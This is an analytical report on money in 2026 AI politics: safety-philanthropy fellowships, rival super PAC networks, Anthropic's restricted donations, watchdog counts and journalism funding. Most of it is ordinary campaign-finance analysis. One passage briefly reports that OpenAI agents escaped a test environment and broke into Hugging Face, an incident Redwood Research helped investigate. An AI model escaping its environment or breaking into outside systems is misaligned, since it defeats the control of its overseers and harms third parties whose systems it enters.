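Critics cited by Politico said that a funder tied to OpenAI and Anthropic shouldn't pay people who advise on rules for those companies. They also said the fellows' network would draw Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules that would constrain AI companies sooner. Lazzaro went further and called the influence covert. That is too strong for at least some of the work, since Horizon has published profiles describing what its fellows did.

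The Washington Examiner found two such profiles that mention controls on chip exports, a policy many effective altruists favour. One fellow had supported export controls while working for the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and the other had researched them at the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers them. Both received offers to stay in government.

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, hosted a fellow and in August 2025 introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority for advanced chips. His office did not answer when the paper asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill. The fellow had an opportunity to influence it, but many Republicans who worry about China wanted such a law anyway.

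Horizon replied that it doesn't take policy positions or screen applicants for their views, and that host offices direct the fellows' work. Some fellows have published essays criticising apocalyptic arguments about AI. The Washington Examiner counted nine placements with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats, which makes a partisan purpose unlikely. None of this fully answers the complaint about conflicts, because a funder can shape policy by choosing which subjects it provides experts on, even if it never tells them what to think.

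Politico published a similar report that December about fellows partly funded by technology companies. According to The Asia Business Daily's *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers*, the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) had sent six AI specialists to the Senate. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia covered about 35 per cent of the programme's costs. Google and OpenAI had not previously funded the association's technology programmes.

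Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who advised OpenAI, had proposed the programme to the association's chief executive over dinner in July. He told Politico that this was a personal initiative and that he hadn't discussed it with any company he worked for. He said he had informed "friends", who decided for themselves whether to pay for it.

| | Horizon fellows | AAAS AI fellows |
|---|---|---|
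| Known funders | Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures; other donors through a community foundation | Five technology companies, about 35 per cent; foundations, nonprofits and individuals, the rest |
| Size in 2023 | More than a dozen, in Congress, agencies and think tanks | Six, all in the Senate |
| Conflict alleged | The funder has policy aims and ties to AI companies | The funders would have to obey the resulting laws |
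| Reply | Host offices direct the work; no screening for views | Companies have no say in hiring or placement |

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called both arrangements a conflict of interest. His description of the first, that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress", fits the second better. Moskovitz's fortune comes from Facebook, and Open Philanthropy doesn't build AI models, but it does have links to people who do. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) describes Coefficient Giving as having close ties to many top AI executives, especially at Anthropic.

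Some offices took part in both programmes. Akin Gump's *Senator Offices Appoint Technical AI Advisors* (2023) lists the Senate Banking Committee and five senators, including Heinrich and Rounds, as the hosts of the six AAAS fellows. It doesn't list Schumer, although The Asia Business Daily does. Congressional officials told Politico that they lacked the money and staff to do without such help, which explains why offices accept fellows funded by either kind of donor. Neither programme's critics identified a passage of legislation that a fellow had written to suit a funder.

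### Pressure from politicians and rivals

Later scrutiny came increasingly from people with a stake in the dispute. In November 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, asked the Justice Department whether the Centre for the Governance of AI should have registered as a foreign agent. Open Philanthropy helped fund the centre, a British research group.

In 2025, while Elon Musk was suing OpenAI over its restructuring plans, the company used the lawsuit to subpoena several nonprofits that had criticized it, including Encode and The Midas Project, to find out whether he was backing them. Nathan Calvin of Encode said that a sheriff's deputy had served the papers at his home, and that OpenAI had also demanded his private messages about SB 53, a state bill. He denied that Musk funded Encode. OpenAI answered that it had good reason to ask, because Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side of the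 case. That may justify questions about Musk's money, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI needed messages about the bill.

*How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Trump administration officials attacked the wider effective altruism movement in September 2026 for promoting AI "doom". Critics called the attack a distraction from growing public concern about AI. *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push* (Mizell, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving was considering a $1 billion AI programme, and relays accusations that its network was running a coordinated campaign of "doomerism".

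Funders can amplify public worry about AI, but they probably didn't create it. A 2025 Gallup poll showed that most Americans already wanted AI safety rules, and presumably few of them had heard of Coefficient Giving.

The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, tried to document the coordination in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*. It alleged a "premeditated effort" to exploit an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A week after the incident became public, 1,300 employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking the government to slow automated AI development.

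Most of the evidence is old jobs, accounts on an effective altruism forum, a conference talk from 2016 and donations to the same committees. These facts show that many of the people share a social circle, but not that they planned anything together. The paper also treats the introduction of Jay Obernolte's FRONTIER Act on 23 July as part of the response to the incident, although he and Lori Trahan had circulated a draft in June. It is more convincing on Encode, which gave the open letter organisational support and discloses funding from two organisations prominent in the movement.

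The movement's finances suggest a different conflict of interest. A $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving supports Redwood Research, a nonprofit that helped investigate the Hugging Face incident. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the next wave of safety money, which she puts at $40 billion a year, depends on two stock market listings. That figure is much larger than the $1 billion programme that Mizell reported, and nobody can know the actual amount before the shares trade. But if safety work comes to rely on the value of AI companies, a law that cut their value would also cut its funding. Safety groups would then have a financial reason to be lenient with the companies, which is the opposite of what the administration's allies accuse them of.

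Congress was also investigating nonprofits that autumn, though for a different reason. On 22 September two House Republican chairmen, Jason Smith and John Moolenaar, asked the Treasury and the IRS to examine tax-exempt groups that they accused of using Chinese-linked money to oppose data centres. RedState's *Congress Follows the Money Behind Anti-Data Center Push* (2026) reports that the People's Forum, BreakThrough News and Tricontinental had refused to hand over documents and received subpoenas in July. These left-wing organisations have no evident connection to Coefficient Giving or Anthropic, so the inquiry is not about safety philanthropy.

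### The Public First network

Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First Action in 2025 to oppose Leading the Future. Three super PACs work alongside this 501(c)(4) group: Jobs and Democracy supports Democrats, Defending Our Values supports Republicans, and Public First supports both.

The press often treats the network as Anthropic's. The Stanford Review, for example, wrote that Anthropic was the network's primary funder. The group's announced totals don't support this.

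| Date in 2026 | Total Public First Action announced | Anthropic's gifts to date | Anthropic's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Nearly $50 million | $20 million | Slightly over 40 per cent |
| 30 June | Over $80 million | $20 million | Under 25 per cent |
| 21 July | No new total; over $100 million if the second gift is added | $40 million | Under 40 per cent |

The June figure comes from Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), which also reports that $20 million had arrived in the previous ten days and that Anthropic had given nothing since February. Outsiders can't check these totals, and the group may have counted pledges, as Leading the Future apparently did. Still, Anthropic is easily the largest known donor, and the remaining $60 million or so came mostly from people the public can't identify.

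Some of the anonymous money has gone toward elections. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* found that Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million to the super PACs by the end of March. Anthropic had barred the use of its gift this way, so the money must have come from other donors. Public First Action declined to discuss who they were.

Six people had given to the super PACs directly, which made their names public. They included Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, and Peter Lofgren, another Anthropic researcher. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the most, $500,000. He told Transformer that routing money through a nonprofit "seems pretty standard". The practice is standard in Washington, but keeping donors secret is awkward for a group whose website lists "Accountability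 and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue.

Baeza Garcia (2026) reported on 16 July, in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*, that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave $1 million to a super PAC in the network. The sum is small compared with the company's gifts, but the super PAC could spend it on campaign advertisements. The ban on political contributions by government contractors doesn't cover their executives' own money.

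By late October the network had spent $23.3 million on primaries and $1.1 million on the general election. It spent $13.2 million on the race that Bores lost. It also spent $1.6 million supporting Representative Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, and $1.5 million supporting Carlos De La Cruz, a Texas Republican. Outside the Bores race, it spent about $7.4 million on Republican primaries and $2.8 million on Democratic ones.

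The network also backed Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53 and was running for Nancy Pelosi's House seat in San Francisco. Reports in October put this support at $3.5 million, but that doesn't fit the totals above. Spending on other candidates accounts for almost all of the primary total, and $3.5 million is three times the general-election total. The reported amount may include money the network had promised but not yet spent, or some of the nonprofit's spending that the federal count left out.

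### What Anthropic's gifts could pay for

Anthropic announced its first $20 million for Public First Action on 12 February 2026. In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the group would support public education about AI, promote safeguards and work with politicians of both parties. Anthropic did not mention any limit on how the group could use the money.

Many reporters assumed that Anthropic's $20 million gift would pay for campaigns. Birnbaum's story for Bloomberg ran under the headline *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety*, which turned out to be wrong. Pigman (2026), in *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington*, called Public First Action a super PAC. A week after the gift, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) reported that a committee "backed by Anthropic" was spending $450,000 to support Bores.

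The restriction became public in April, after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the ban on contributions by government contractors. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic had restricted its donation "from being used to influence federal elections", according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. Neither Anthropic nor Public First Action had corrected two months of mistaken news stories. The mistake helped both of them, because politicians and donors believed that a very rich company was ready to match Leading the Future's spending.

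On 21 July the company gave another $20 million. Anthropic (2026) stated that neither gift could be used to influence the election of any candidate "for federal, state, or local office". This restriction is broader than the one in the April statement, and Public First Action also works on state races. On the day of the first gift, the group announced advertisements supporting Senator Marsha Blackburn, who was running for governor of Tennessee. The July wording rules out using Anthropic's money for those advertisements, which the April wording would have allowed. The spokesperson in April may simply have been answering a question about federal law.

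The limit on political activity is looser in practice than it sounds. One Public First Action advertisement said that "New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asked viewers to call him about AI safeguards. Gottheimer would probably welcome such an advertisement, but Transformer points out that the tax authorities don't necessarily count it as political activity, because it doesn't tell anyone how to vote.

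Anthropic's restricted gifts can also increase the network's electoral power indirectly, by allowing Public First Action to spend more of other donors' money on elections. Lawyers usually take the limit on a 501(c)(4) group's election work to mean less than half of its spending. If Public First Action spends Anthropic's $40 million entirely on education and lobbying, it could spend almost $40 million from other donors on elections without breaking this rule.

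Transformer concluded in April that without Anthropic's money for campaigns, the network might be "less a competitive counterweight than a paper tiger". At that point, the super PACs had reported spending only $3.5 million. By the end of the primaries, their spending was not far behind Leading the Future's, so other donors evidently made up the shortfall.

### Guardrails Alliance

A second group on the safety side has broader origins. *Guardrails Alliance* (Constantin, 2026) described it at its launch in June 2026 as a $5 million super PAC of technology workers and unions. Curi reported that the group had raised $11.7 million by mid-October. That total includes money raised by its 501(c)(4) arm, so the public can't see all of its donors either.

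The group's main target is Leading the Future. Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance told Reuters that some industry leaders pay "lip service to regulation" while funding a super PAC against candidates who want it. *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026) reported that Guardrails Alliance spent $1.2 million on its first general-election advertisements, which opposed three candidates whom Leading the Future had supported. They were Aaron Flint, a Montana Republican, who lost; Jay Feely, an Arizona Republican; and Representative Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat.

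Some Democrats warned that attacking members of their party could help elect Republicans who are less willing to regulate AI. That objection was weak in Gomez's district, where his opponent was a democratic socialist. A fairer objection is that the group judged candidates by who had supported them, even though some candidates Leading the Future backed, such as Byron Donalds, later supported state rules.

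Individual donors also gave outside both networks. An analysis shared with Curi found that safety groups and donors had spent $48 million on the 2026 races by mid-October, about twice what the Public First network spent. The donors included researchers at OpenAI and Redwood. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund and takes part in New York's effective altruism community, said he started giving because he didn't want AI companies to silence politicians as the crypto industry had in 2024.

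### Anthropic's commercial interest

Anthropic sells AI models in competition with OpenAI. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". On this view, Anthropic exaggerates the danger of AI to win rules that hurt its smaller competitors. Pigman reports that Sacks also accused the company of employing Democratic staff to lobby for the Biden administration's AI policies.

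The Campaign Legal Center makes a different criticism, placing Anthropic with OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz in "Big AI", a small group of companies and investors that all profit from the technology and want to decide how governments regulate it. OpenAI and Anthropic are each worth close to $1 trillion and are preparing to sell shares to the public. In the Campaign Legal Center's view, Anthropic's support for stricter rules makes little difference, because voters lose influence when a few companies pay for both sides of the argument.

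In its February announcement, Anthropic anticipated the charge of self-interest by saying that its policies were not for its own benefit, since effective rules would mean "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less". It also denied trying to hold back smaller developers, because it thinks transparency rules should apply only to companies that build the most powerful models.

The laws Anthropic has supported are consistent with this answer. SB 53, for example, exempts nearly every start-up from its heavier duties. In July Anthropic went further and called for independent testing, civil penalties and a way for governments to delay or block dangerous models, including Anthropic's own. A company that only wanted to burden its rivals would take a considerable risk by asking for this.

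But rules can help a large company without hurting small ones. If Anthropic already does most of the testing that a law requires, complying will cost it less than it costs a rival of the same size that does not. Anthropic would benefit more directly from some of the other policies it wants, such as tighter export controls on advanced chips, which would slow its Chinese competitors, and action against "distillation attacks", in which a rival trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a better one. There are national security arguments for both policies, but they would also protect Anthropic's revenue.

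## Who investigates the funders, and what has followed

Most stories about AI political money start with public filings. A watchdog group sorts the filings by candidate or donor, a reporter adds interviews, and a politician may then use the story. An error or omission in the filings can carry through to every later account.

### From a filing to a headline

Think Big attacked Alex Bores in this way. Shortly before the June 2026 primary, the progressive group Demand Progress launched AI Money Watch, a website that uses Federal Election Commission (FEC) filings to track spending by the Leading the Future network. Common Dreams reported at the launch that the network had spent $5.7 million against Bores, $1.4 million for Jesse Jackson Jr. and $982,000 for Representative Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat who faced a challenger from the left.

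The site listed all 21 races where Leading the Future's affiliates had spent money and the 13 candidates the network had endorsed. That saves voters from searching two committees' reports, but the site covers only one network. A Manhattan voter who relied on it would have seen the money spent against Bores but none of the millions the Public First network was spending to support him.

Common Dreams also repeated the network's announced total of $125 million instead of the roughly $75 million in the filings. It described AI super PACs' spending as "dark money", although the filings named almost all of Leading the Future's donors.

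Colin McGlynn, Demand Progress's AI policy adviser, said candidates lose credibility if they take money from people who want no regulation. But a candidate can't stop a super PAC from advertising on their behalf.

Several stories can depend on a single count, so a reader who finds the same total in several places might wrongly take it as independently confirmed. MarketWatch took its October figure for the affiliates' spending, about $34 million, from the Tech Oversight Project, and also quoted that group's deputy director on why Leading the Future was struggling. Newmoney carried the MarketWatch report in Greek.

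Reporters who go through the filings themselves sometimes find more. For *Crypto and AI-Funded Super PACs Are Metastasizing*, Moore reviewed the filings of 14 federal and state super PACs funded by the AI and crypto industries and found that the original source of the money in Public First's super PACs was unknown.

Some of this reporting concerns politicians who are now writing AI policy. Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'* cites a finding by The Lever, an investigative news site, that the five-member AI commission convened by House Minority Leader Hakeem Jeffries was full of Democrats who had received outsized support from AI-linked super PACs, executives and investors. Two of the members, Valerie Foushee and Josh Gottheimer, had appeared in advertisements from the Public First network, so the finding is awkward for both sides of the debate over AI regulation.

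### What Public Citizen counts

The watchdog Public Citizen published the most widely used totals. *The Rise of Corporate Supremacist Super PACs* (Claypool, 2026) counts contributions of $5,000 or more from for-profit companies to super PACs and to hybrid PACs, which keep a separate account for gifts to candidates. It uses OpenSecrets data for 2010 to 2024 and FEC data for 2026. By the end of March, companies had given $517 million for the midterms. Technology and AI companies gave $60 million of this, including $50.1 million to Leading the Future.

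These rules leave out a lot of AI money. The Brockmans gave their $25 million as individuals, Meta's $65 million went to state committees, and Anthropic's $20 million went to a nonprofit. Claypool mentions all three gifts and warns that the true corporate total is certainly higher. But his tables include Leading the Future and not its main opponent. He writes that Anthropic's money "does not yet appear" in FEC disclosures, although Anthropic had already said the nonprofit could not use it to influence federal elections.

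Claypool calls these contributions "spending", but a super PAC may hold the money for months before spending it. Leading the Future still had about $51 million in the bank on 31 March.

Public Citizen's *New Report Exposes Unprecedented Corporate Spending in 2026 Midterm Elections* added second-quarter figures, bringing the total to $646 million. The largest recipients of the new money were a sports-betting super PAC, a group associated with the Koch brothers and MAGA Inc., which supports President Trump. Leading the Future's receipts hardly changed that quarter, so AI super PACs did not drive the increase. Lisa Gilbert, Public Citizen's co-president, blamed a "massive influx of dark money", although the total includes only disclosed gifts.

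Public Citizen campaigns against corporate political money, so it has a reason to emphasise large totals. "Corporate supremacist" is a campaigner's label. But anyone can check its figures against the same filings.

### Who pays the investigators

Public Citizen says it has more than a million members and supporters. In the acknowledgements, Claypool thanks colleagues and credits OpenSecrets for data but does not say who paid for the work. A nonprofit that campaigns against anonymous money can legally keep its own funders private. Undisclosed funding matters less for a total that others can recalculate than for an investigation that relies on the investigator's judgement.

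Some of the journalism has more obvious ties to safety philanthropy. Transformer has investigated Leading the Future, OpenAI and Meta, and Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists it as a project of the Tarbell Center. The center's funders include Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute, all of which support work on severe risks from AI.

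Transformer has also published stories that were inconvenient for the safety side. It revealed the restriction on Anthropic's gift and criticised Public First Action for keeping its donors secret. These stories are good evidence of its independence, though its funders may still influence how much attention it gives to AI safety.

### The dispute over Tarbell fellows

The Tarbell Center also places early-career reporters in established newsrooms. According to its *Fund AI Journalism That Holds Power Accountable*, fellows receive up to $70,000 and spend nine months at a host newsroom such as Bloomberg, TIME, The Guardian or The Verge.

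In late 2025, OpenAI privately complained to NBC News about an October article written by a Tarbell fellow. Its representatives objected that one of Tarbell's funders was the Future of Life Institute, which the article mentioned. *How AI coverage has been funded by AI critics* (Roush, 2025) quotes Semafor's account of the complaint.

Tarbell replied that it keeps a "strict firewall" between its funding and its fellows' work, according to Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*. OpenAI declined to comment to Semafor. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* criticised the programme but acknowledged that host outlets apply their usual fact-checking to fellows' stories. It argued that the money still amplifies their coverage, and noted that NBC had announced major layoffs that October. A newsroom losing staff has more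 reason to accept a reporter paid by someone else.

OpenAI's objection points to a real conflict of interest. If an article quotes an organisation that helped pay its author, readers should be told. But the complaint, as reported, was about the author's funding and did not identify a false statement. To show bias, critics would have to compare fellows' articles with those of other reporters at the same outlets, and none of these accounts includes such a comparison.

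The firewall also doesn't address how Tarbell chooses its fellows. Tarbell has said its ideal applicants are concerned about the risks of advanced AI. Such reporters may be accurate and still notice different stories from colleagues who worry more about jobs or copyright.

The argument has since become harsher. Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* calls the programme part of a "Billionaire-Backed AI Fear Factory" and traces much of its money to Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. The list of donors is useful, but it doesn't show whether any article is accurate.

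AI companies also pay for journalism. According to Nieman Lab's *OpenAI will fund four Axios local newsrooms* (2025), OpenAI is funding four local Axios newsrooms for three years, beginning with Pittsburgh, and Axios would only describe the sum as "significant". Axios also reports on Leading the Future's finances.

In 2023 OpenAI gave the American Journalism Project, which supports nonprofit local news, $5 million in cash and $5 million in technical credits. Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026) reports that OpenAI has renewed the funding. The company also helps newspapers hire AI engineers, according to its *Supporting journalism from classrooms to newsrooms*. Most of this money pays for local reporting and software, while Tarbell pays for reporters on the AI beat. OpenAI's support is therefore less directly tied to coverage of AI policy, although a publisher that depends on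 it might hesitate to offend the company.

### What changed afterwards

Scrutiny has had some visible effects, but people often credit it with more than the evidence supports.

| Development | Connection to scrutiny | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future ended its work with a vendor that used the news site Acutus | It announced this in reply to Tyler Johnston's investigation | Strong |
| OpenAI publicly distanced itself from Leading the Future | Employees had demanded an explanation weeks earlier | Strong |
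| Greg Brockman stopped giving to Leading the Future | He told staff that the group had become a distraction | Strong for staff pressure; moderate for press coverage |
| OpenAI employees pledged over $200,000 to Guardrails Alliance | Staff had criticised Brockman's gift | Fairly strong |
| Some candidates disowned technology money | They faced public criticism of it, but may also have followed the polls | Moderate |
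| Customers pledged to cancel ChatGPT | The protest also concerned Brockman's support for Trump | Weak |
| Members of Congress proposed limits on super PACs | The proposals address political money in general | Weak |
| FEC action on the Campaign Legal Center's complaint | The commission has made no finding | None so far |

### Greg Brockman's second $25 million

Brockman told OpenAI's staff in June 2026 that he had no plans to give more, though some news reports say he backed out in September. The New York Times revealed his statement on 30 September (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). Leading the Future had told the newspaper in February that the Brockmans' second $25 million would arrive in the first quarter, but it had not arrived by the end of the second.

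OpenAI employees pressed the company's policy chief, Chris Lehane, about the super PAC at a tense meeting in May, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. On 1 June, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon previewed a blog post for staff, Lovely (2026) reported for Semafor in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*. OpenAI published the post that day, writing that "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI".

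Ten days later Brockman told staff in a Slack message that he felt "terrible" that Leading the Future "keeps reflecting on the company". He and his wife had given $25 million and had "no plans to donate more at this time".

These dates rule out some explanations. NDTV Profit reported that he made his decision after the Bores race, but he wrote the message about twelve days before the primary. The Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC, credited pressure from inside and outside OpenAI. Employees pledged their $200,000 to that group only in July, so the pledge can't have changed his mind.

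Staff pressure is the best-supported explanation, since Brockman told employees that the group had become a distraction for them. According to the Emirati newspaper Emarat Al Youm's summary of the Semafor report, employees also warned that the company might lose talented people to Anthropic. But the payment was already late at the end of March, before the May meeting, so Brockman may have had doubts earlier. He said in a May interview that he disagreed with some of the group's spending.

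Press coverage probably contributed. In May, reporters had revealed the payments offered to influencers, and the Campaign Legal Center had filed its complaint about the network's vendors. Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, welcomed the company's statement and said he disliked "a lot of things I've heard about LTF", but he did not name a particular article.

Questions about OpenAI's role continued after the statement. Transformer reported that Nathan Leamer of Build American AI, who had already called OpenAI a funder, also wrote that "the corporate funders all have a say". A spokesperson for Leading the Future said Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto made all its decisions. OpenAI said the Brockmans had not donated to Build American AI either.

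If the donors do "have a say", the spokesperson's account of who makes the decisions is incomplete. Transformer also reports that people in AI policy circles believe Lehane chose Vlasto to help lead the super PAC. Neither organisation denied it when asked.

Without the second $25 million, Leading the Future depends more heavily on Andreessen Horowitz and the firm's founders.

### Customers, candidates and lawmakers

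The campaign QuitGPT claimed in June that 700,000 people had pledged to cancel ChatGPT, according to Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026). This is the campaign's own figure, and it doesn't show how many people actually cancelled. The Brockmans had also given $25 million to MAGA Inc., so many signers may have cared more about Trump than about AI safety laws.

When the news about Brockman broke, Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, said "the pressure is working" and urged all Democrats to reject money from AI billionaires. He said progressives had tried to make Leading the Future "as toxic as AIPAC", the pro-Israel lobbying group. Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project, a left-leaning group that opposes corporate influence, told MarketWatch that candidates no longer wanted the super PAC's support.

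Such claims are hard to test by looking for returned donations, because a candidate can refuse a direct donation but can only disown an independent advertisement. Sara Hernandez and Eric Lucan both disowned such advertisements in California, but each had an electoral reason to do so, whether or not they objected to the donors' policies.

The bills Public Citizen supports also have broader aims. Representative Summer Lee and Senator Bernie Sanders proposed abolishing super PACs, and other Democrats reintroduced the DISCLOSE Act, which would expose the donors behind dark money. AI spending gives their supporters a new example, but the campaign for these changes began long before Leading the Future existed. Claypool complains that Congress as a whole has not acted.

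### The White House and Innovation Council Action

The White House put pressure on Leading the Future for a different reason, reportedly political loyalty. Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* cites an October 2025 NBC News report that officials were unhappy about the industry's donations to the group. The group supports Democrats as well as Republicans, and Vlasto came from Democratic politics. The White House had little reason to object to the donors themselves, since Brockman and Andreessen also supported Trump.

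At the end of March 2026, Taylor Budowich, a former White House deputy chief of staff, announced a rival called Innovation Council Action. It claimed to have $100 million to promote Trump's AI agenda, and David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, welcomed it. Budowich told Fox that the group would support policymakers who stood with the president and "hold accountable the ones who don't", according to Futurism.

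Innovation Council Action is a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, although Futurism calls it a super PAC. If Republican donors had moved their money to it from Leading the Future, the public would have known less about who was paying.

By June, Transformer could find no sign of the $100 million. Federal records showed no election spending or gifts to other committees by the group, and Transformer found no advertisements it had bought on Meta or Google. A video celebrating American AI companies had 15 views on YouTube. On 29 April one of the group's directors, Charles Gantt, filed to dissolve the nonprofit, then reversed the filing eleven minutes later. The next day he filed to close a PAC with a similar name and the same website.

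A spokesperson said that earlier reports on the group's spending and structure were still accurate and had never been about the closed PAC. The group could have been saving its money for November or spending it in ways that would not appear in public records for months. But it had missed most of the primaries, where Leading the Future was concentrating its money.

Spending totals from the autumn appear to support the White House's complaint, but they combine the Leading the Future and Public First networks. Common Dreams cites a New York Times analysis that found the four main AI super PACs had spent $28 million supporting Democrats and nearly $19 million supporting Republicans. Public First spent about $13 million on the Bores race alone, and without that money Republicans would have received more support than Democrats.

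Trump remained friendly with the industry's leaders. In late September he met AI executives who, by Public Citizen's count, had together given more than $220 million to his super PAC and other projects. Afterwards he said that the industry should police itself. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen said the executives had "effectively bought themselves a seat at the AI regulatory table". The gifts may well have helped them get the meeting, but Trump already opposed stricter rules.

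### After the election

Public First called the November results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). According to the article's summary, most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. That is hard to reconcile with the fact that 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won, unless the summary refers only to competitive races.

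Guardrails Alliance could point to more specific results. It spent over $1 million each against Jimmy Gomez and Aaron Flint, and both lost, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. Each could have lost for other reasons, since Flint was a Republican in a strongly Democratic year and Gomez lost to a challenger from his left. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project told Wired that Leading the Future had set out to "intimidate" lawmakers into avoiding AI safety. Lawmakers' votes in the new Congress will show more about whether they were intimidated than the two defeats do.

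Both Leading the Future and California Leads plan to spend in the 2028 elections. Leading the Future's network had spent $7.4 million on general-election races by 26 October and reported $34 million in cash, according to Bot Mutiny. Unless it spent heavily in the last week before the election, it can start the next campaign with a large reserve even if Brockman never gives again.

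## The same questions put to both sides

Critics of Leading the Future mostly ask who profits, while critics of the Public First network mostly ask who its donors are. Each question favors the side asking it. It would be fairer to ask the same questions about every funder: whether it would profit from the policies it supports, how much it spends, whether its donors are known, whether it controls what recipients say, and whether anyone has credibly accused it of deception.

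Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) and a project by the researcher Molly White, which includes Citation Needed's *Public First*, are databases built on federal filings that help answer these questions. The table's race spending figures for the two super PAC networks both come from Citation Needed, so they follow the same method.

| Funder | Profits if its policy wins? | Spending | Donors known? | Control over recipients | Credible charge of deception |
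|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade associations and coalitions | Yes, through members' lower costs, though members may disagree | No total for AI safety bills; two New York advertising campaigns cost about $17,000 to $25,000 and over $100,000 | Often the members, rarely what each pays | Staff settle the position; outsiders can't see a large member's influence | Yes: a consultant called Facebook one of many backers of the American Edge Project, which it had founded alone |
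| Leading the Future network | Yes: the main donors run or invest in AI companies | $37.3 million on federal races; nonprofit's spending unknown | Main super PAC's, yes; nonprofit's, no | Leaders say they alone decide; the nonprofit's director wrote that funders "have a say" | Yes: reporters linked its nonprofit to a fake AI critic on X |
| Meta's committees | Yes, though laws on children and data centres may matter more to Meta | $65 million given, $25 million returned | Yes | Direct: a Meta vice president leads the California committee | None prominent, but Meta also founded the American Edge Project |
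| Public First network | Anthropic might; most other donors are unknown | $23.3 million on federal races; nonprofit claims to have raised over $80 million | Direct gifts to super PACs, yes; nonprofit's, only Anthropic | Anthropic barred election use of its gifts; other donors' terms are unknown | Partly: it left mistaken reports about Anthropic's gift uncorrected for two months |
| Safety philanthropy | Not directly; future gifts may depend on AI companies' share prices | At least $14.7 million to the Horizon fellowship programme; no total for policy work | Main funders, yes; gifts through a community foundation, no | Horizon denies it; funders choose the subjects | Weak: critics allege secret coordination but have no documents showing it |

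Readers can't rank the five funders by the spending column, because it mixes election spending, gifts that Meta partly took back and grants made over several years. In the other columns, the industry's funders have the clearer financial stake and the worse record of deception. But the Public First network hides who gave most of its election money, while Leading the Future's main super PAC names its donors.

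Building the Future, the super PAC that advertised for Darline Graham in South Carolina, is an exception to that contrast. Citation Needed classes it as a pro-data-centre arm of Leading the Future's network. The database showed $2.5 million of spending by the group and no receipts. The claim that Leading the Future's network discloses all its election donors therefore has to exclude this late arrival, at least until its post-election report.

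The findings in the deception column also depend on who investigated. The Midas Project, itself a party to the dispute, uncovered much of the online activity linked to Leading the Future. The safety side may have fewer fake accounts, or fewer people may be looking for them. Control is the hardest of the five questions for outsiders to answer, because a funder's instructions are usually in contracts and private messages.

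### Two advertising dollars in the Bores race

Alex Bores's congressional primary shows what voters can and can't learn from disclosure. Think Big (2026), Leading the Future's Democratic arm, reported to the FEC on 14 February that it had paid Lantern Production Consultants $113,611.11 for digital advertising and production against him.

Think Big raised $5.5 million in 2025, with $500,000 from the investor Ron Conway and $5 million from Leading the Future, which sent the money on 15 December. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), filed on 30 January, shows that by the end of 2025 the super PAC had received $25 million from Andreessen Horowitz's management company, $12.5 million each from Greg and Anna Brockman, and $100,000 from Perplexity's affiliate, Perplex AI. The rest of its receipts were bank interest.

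If Think Big paid for the February advertisement from its 2025 money, then on average 45 cents of each dollar came from Andreessen Horowitz, 45 cents from the Brockmans, 9 cents from Conway and less than a cent from Perplexity and the bank. The assumption is reasonable because Think Big had spent only $6.7 million in total by late April. If its next transfer had already arrived, Conway's share would be smaller.

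The same filing also explains the double counting of Andreessen Horowitz's gifts. It lists $25 million from the firm, then attributes $12.5 million of that sum to each of the two founders as a partner. Adding all three entries gives $50 million instead of $25 million.

On this side, the money can be traced only as far as Lantern, the vendor that the Campaign Legal Center suspects of passing money to other firms. Leading the Future did name a pollster that it paid two days before Lantern registered in Delaware. It reported paying Schoen Survey Research $89,000 on 28 October 2025.

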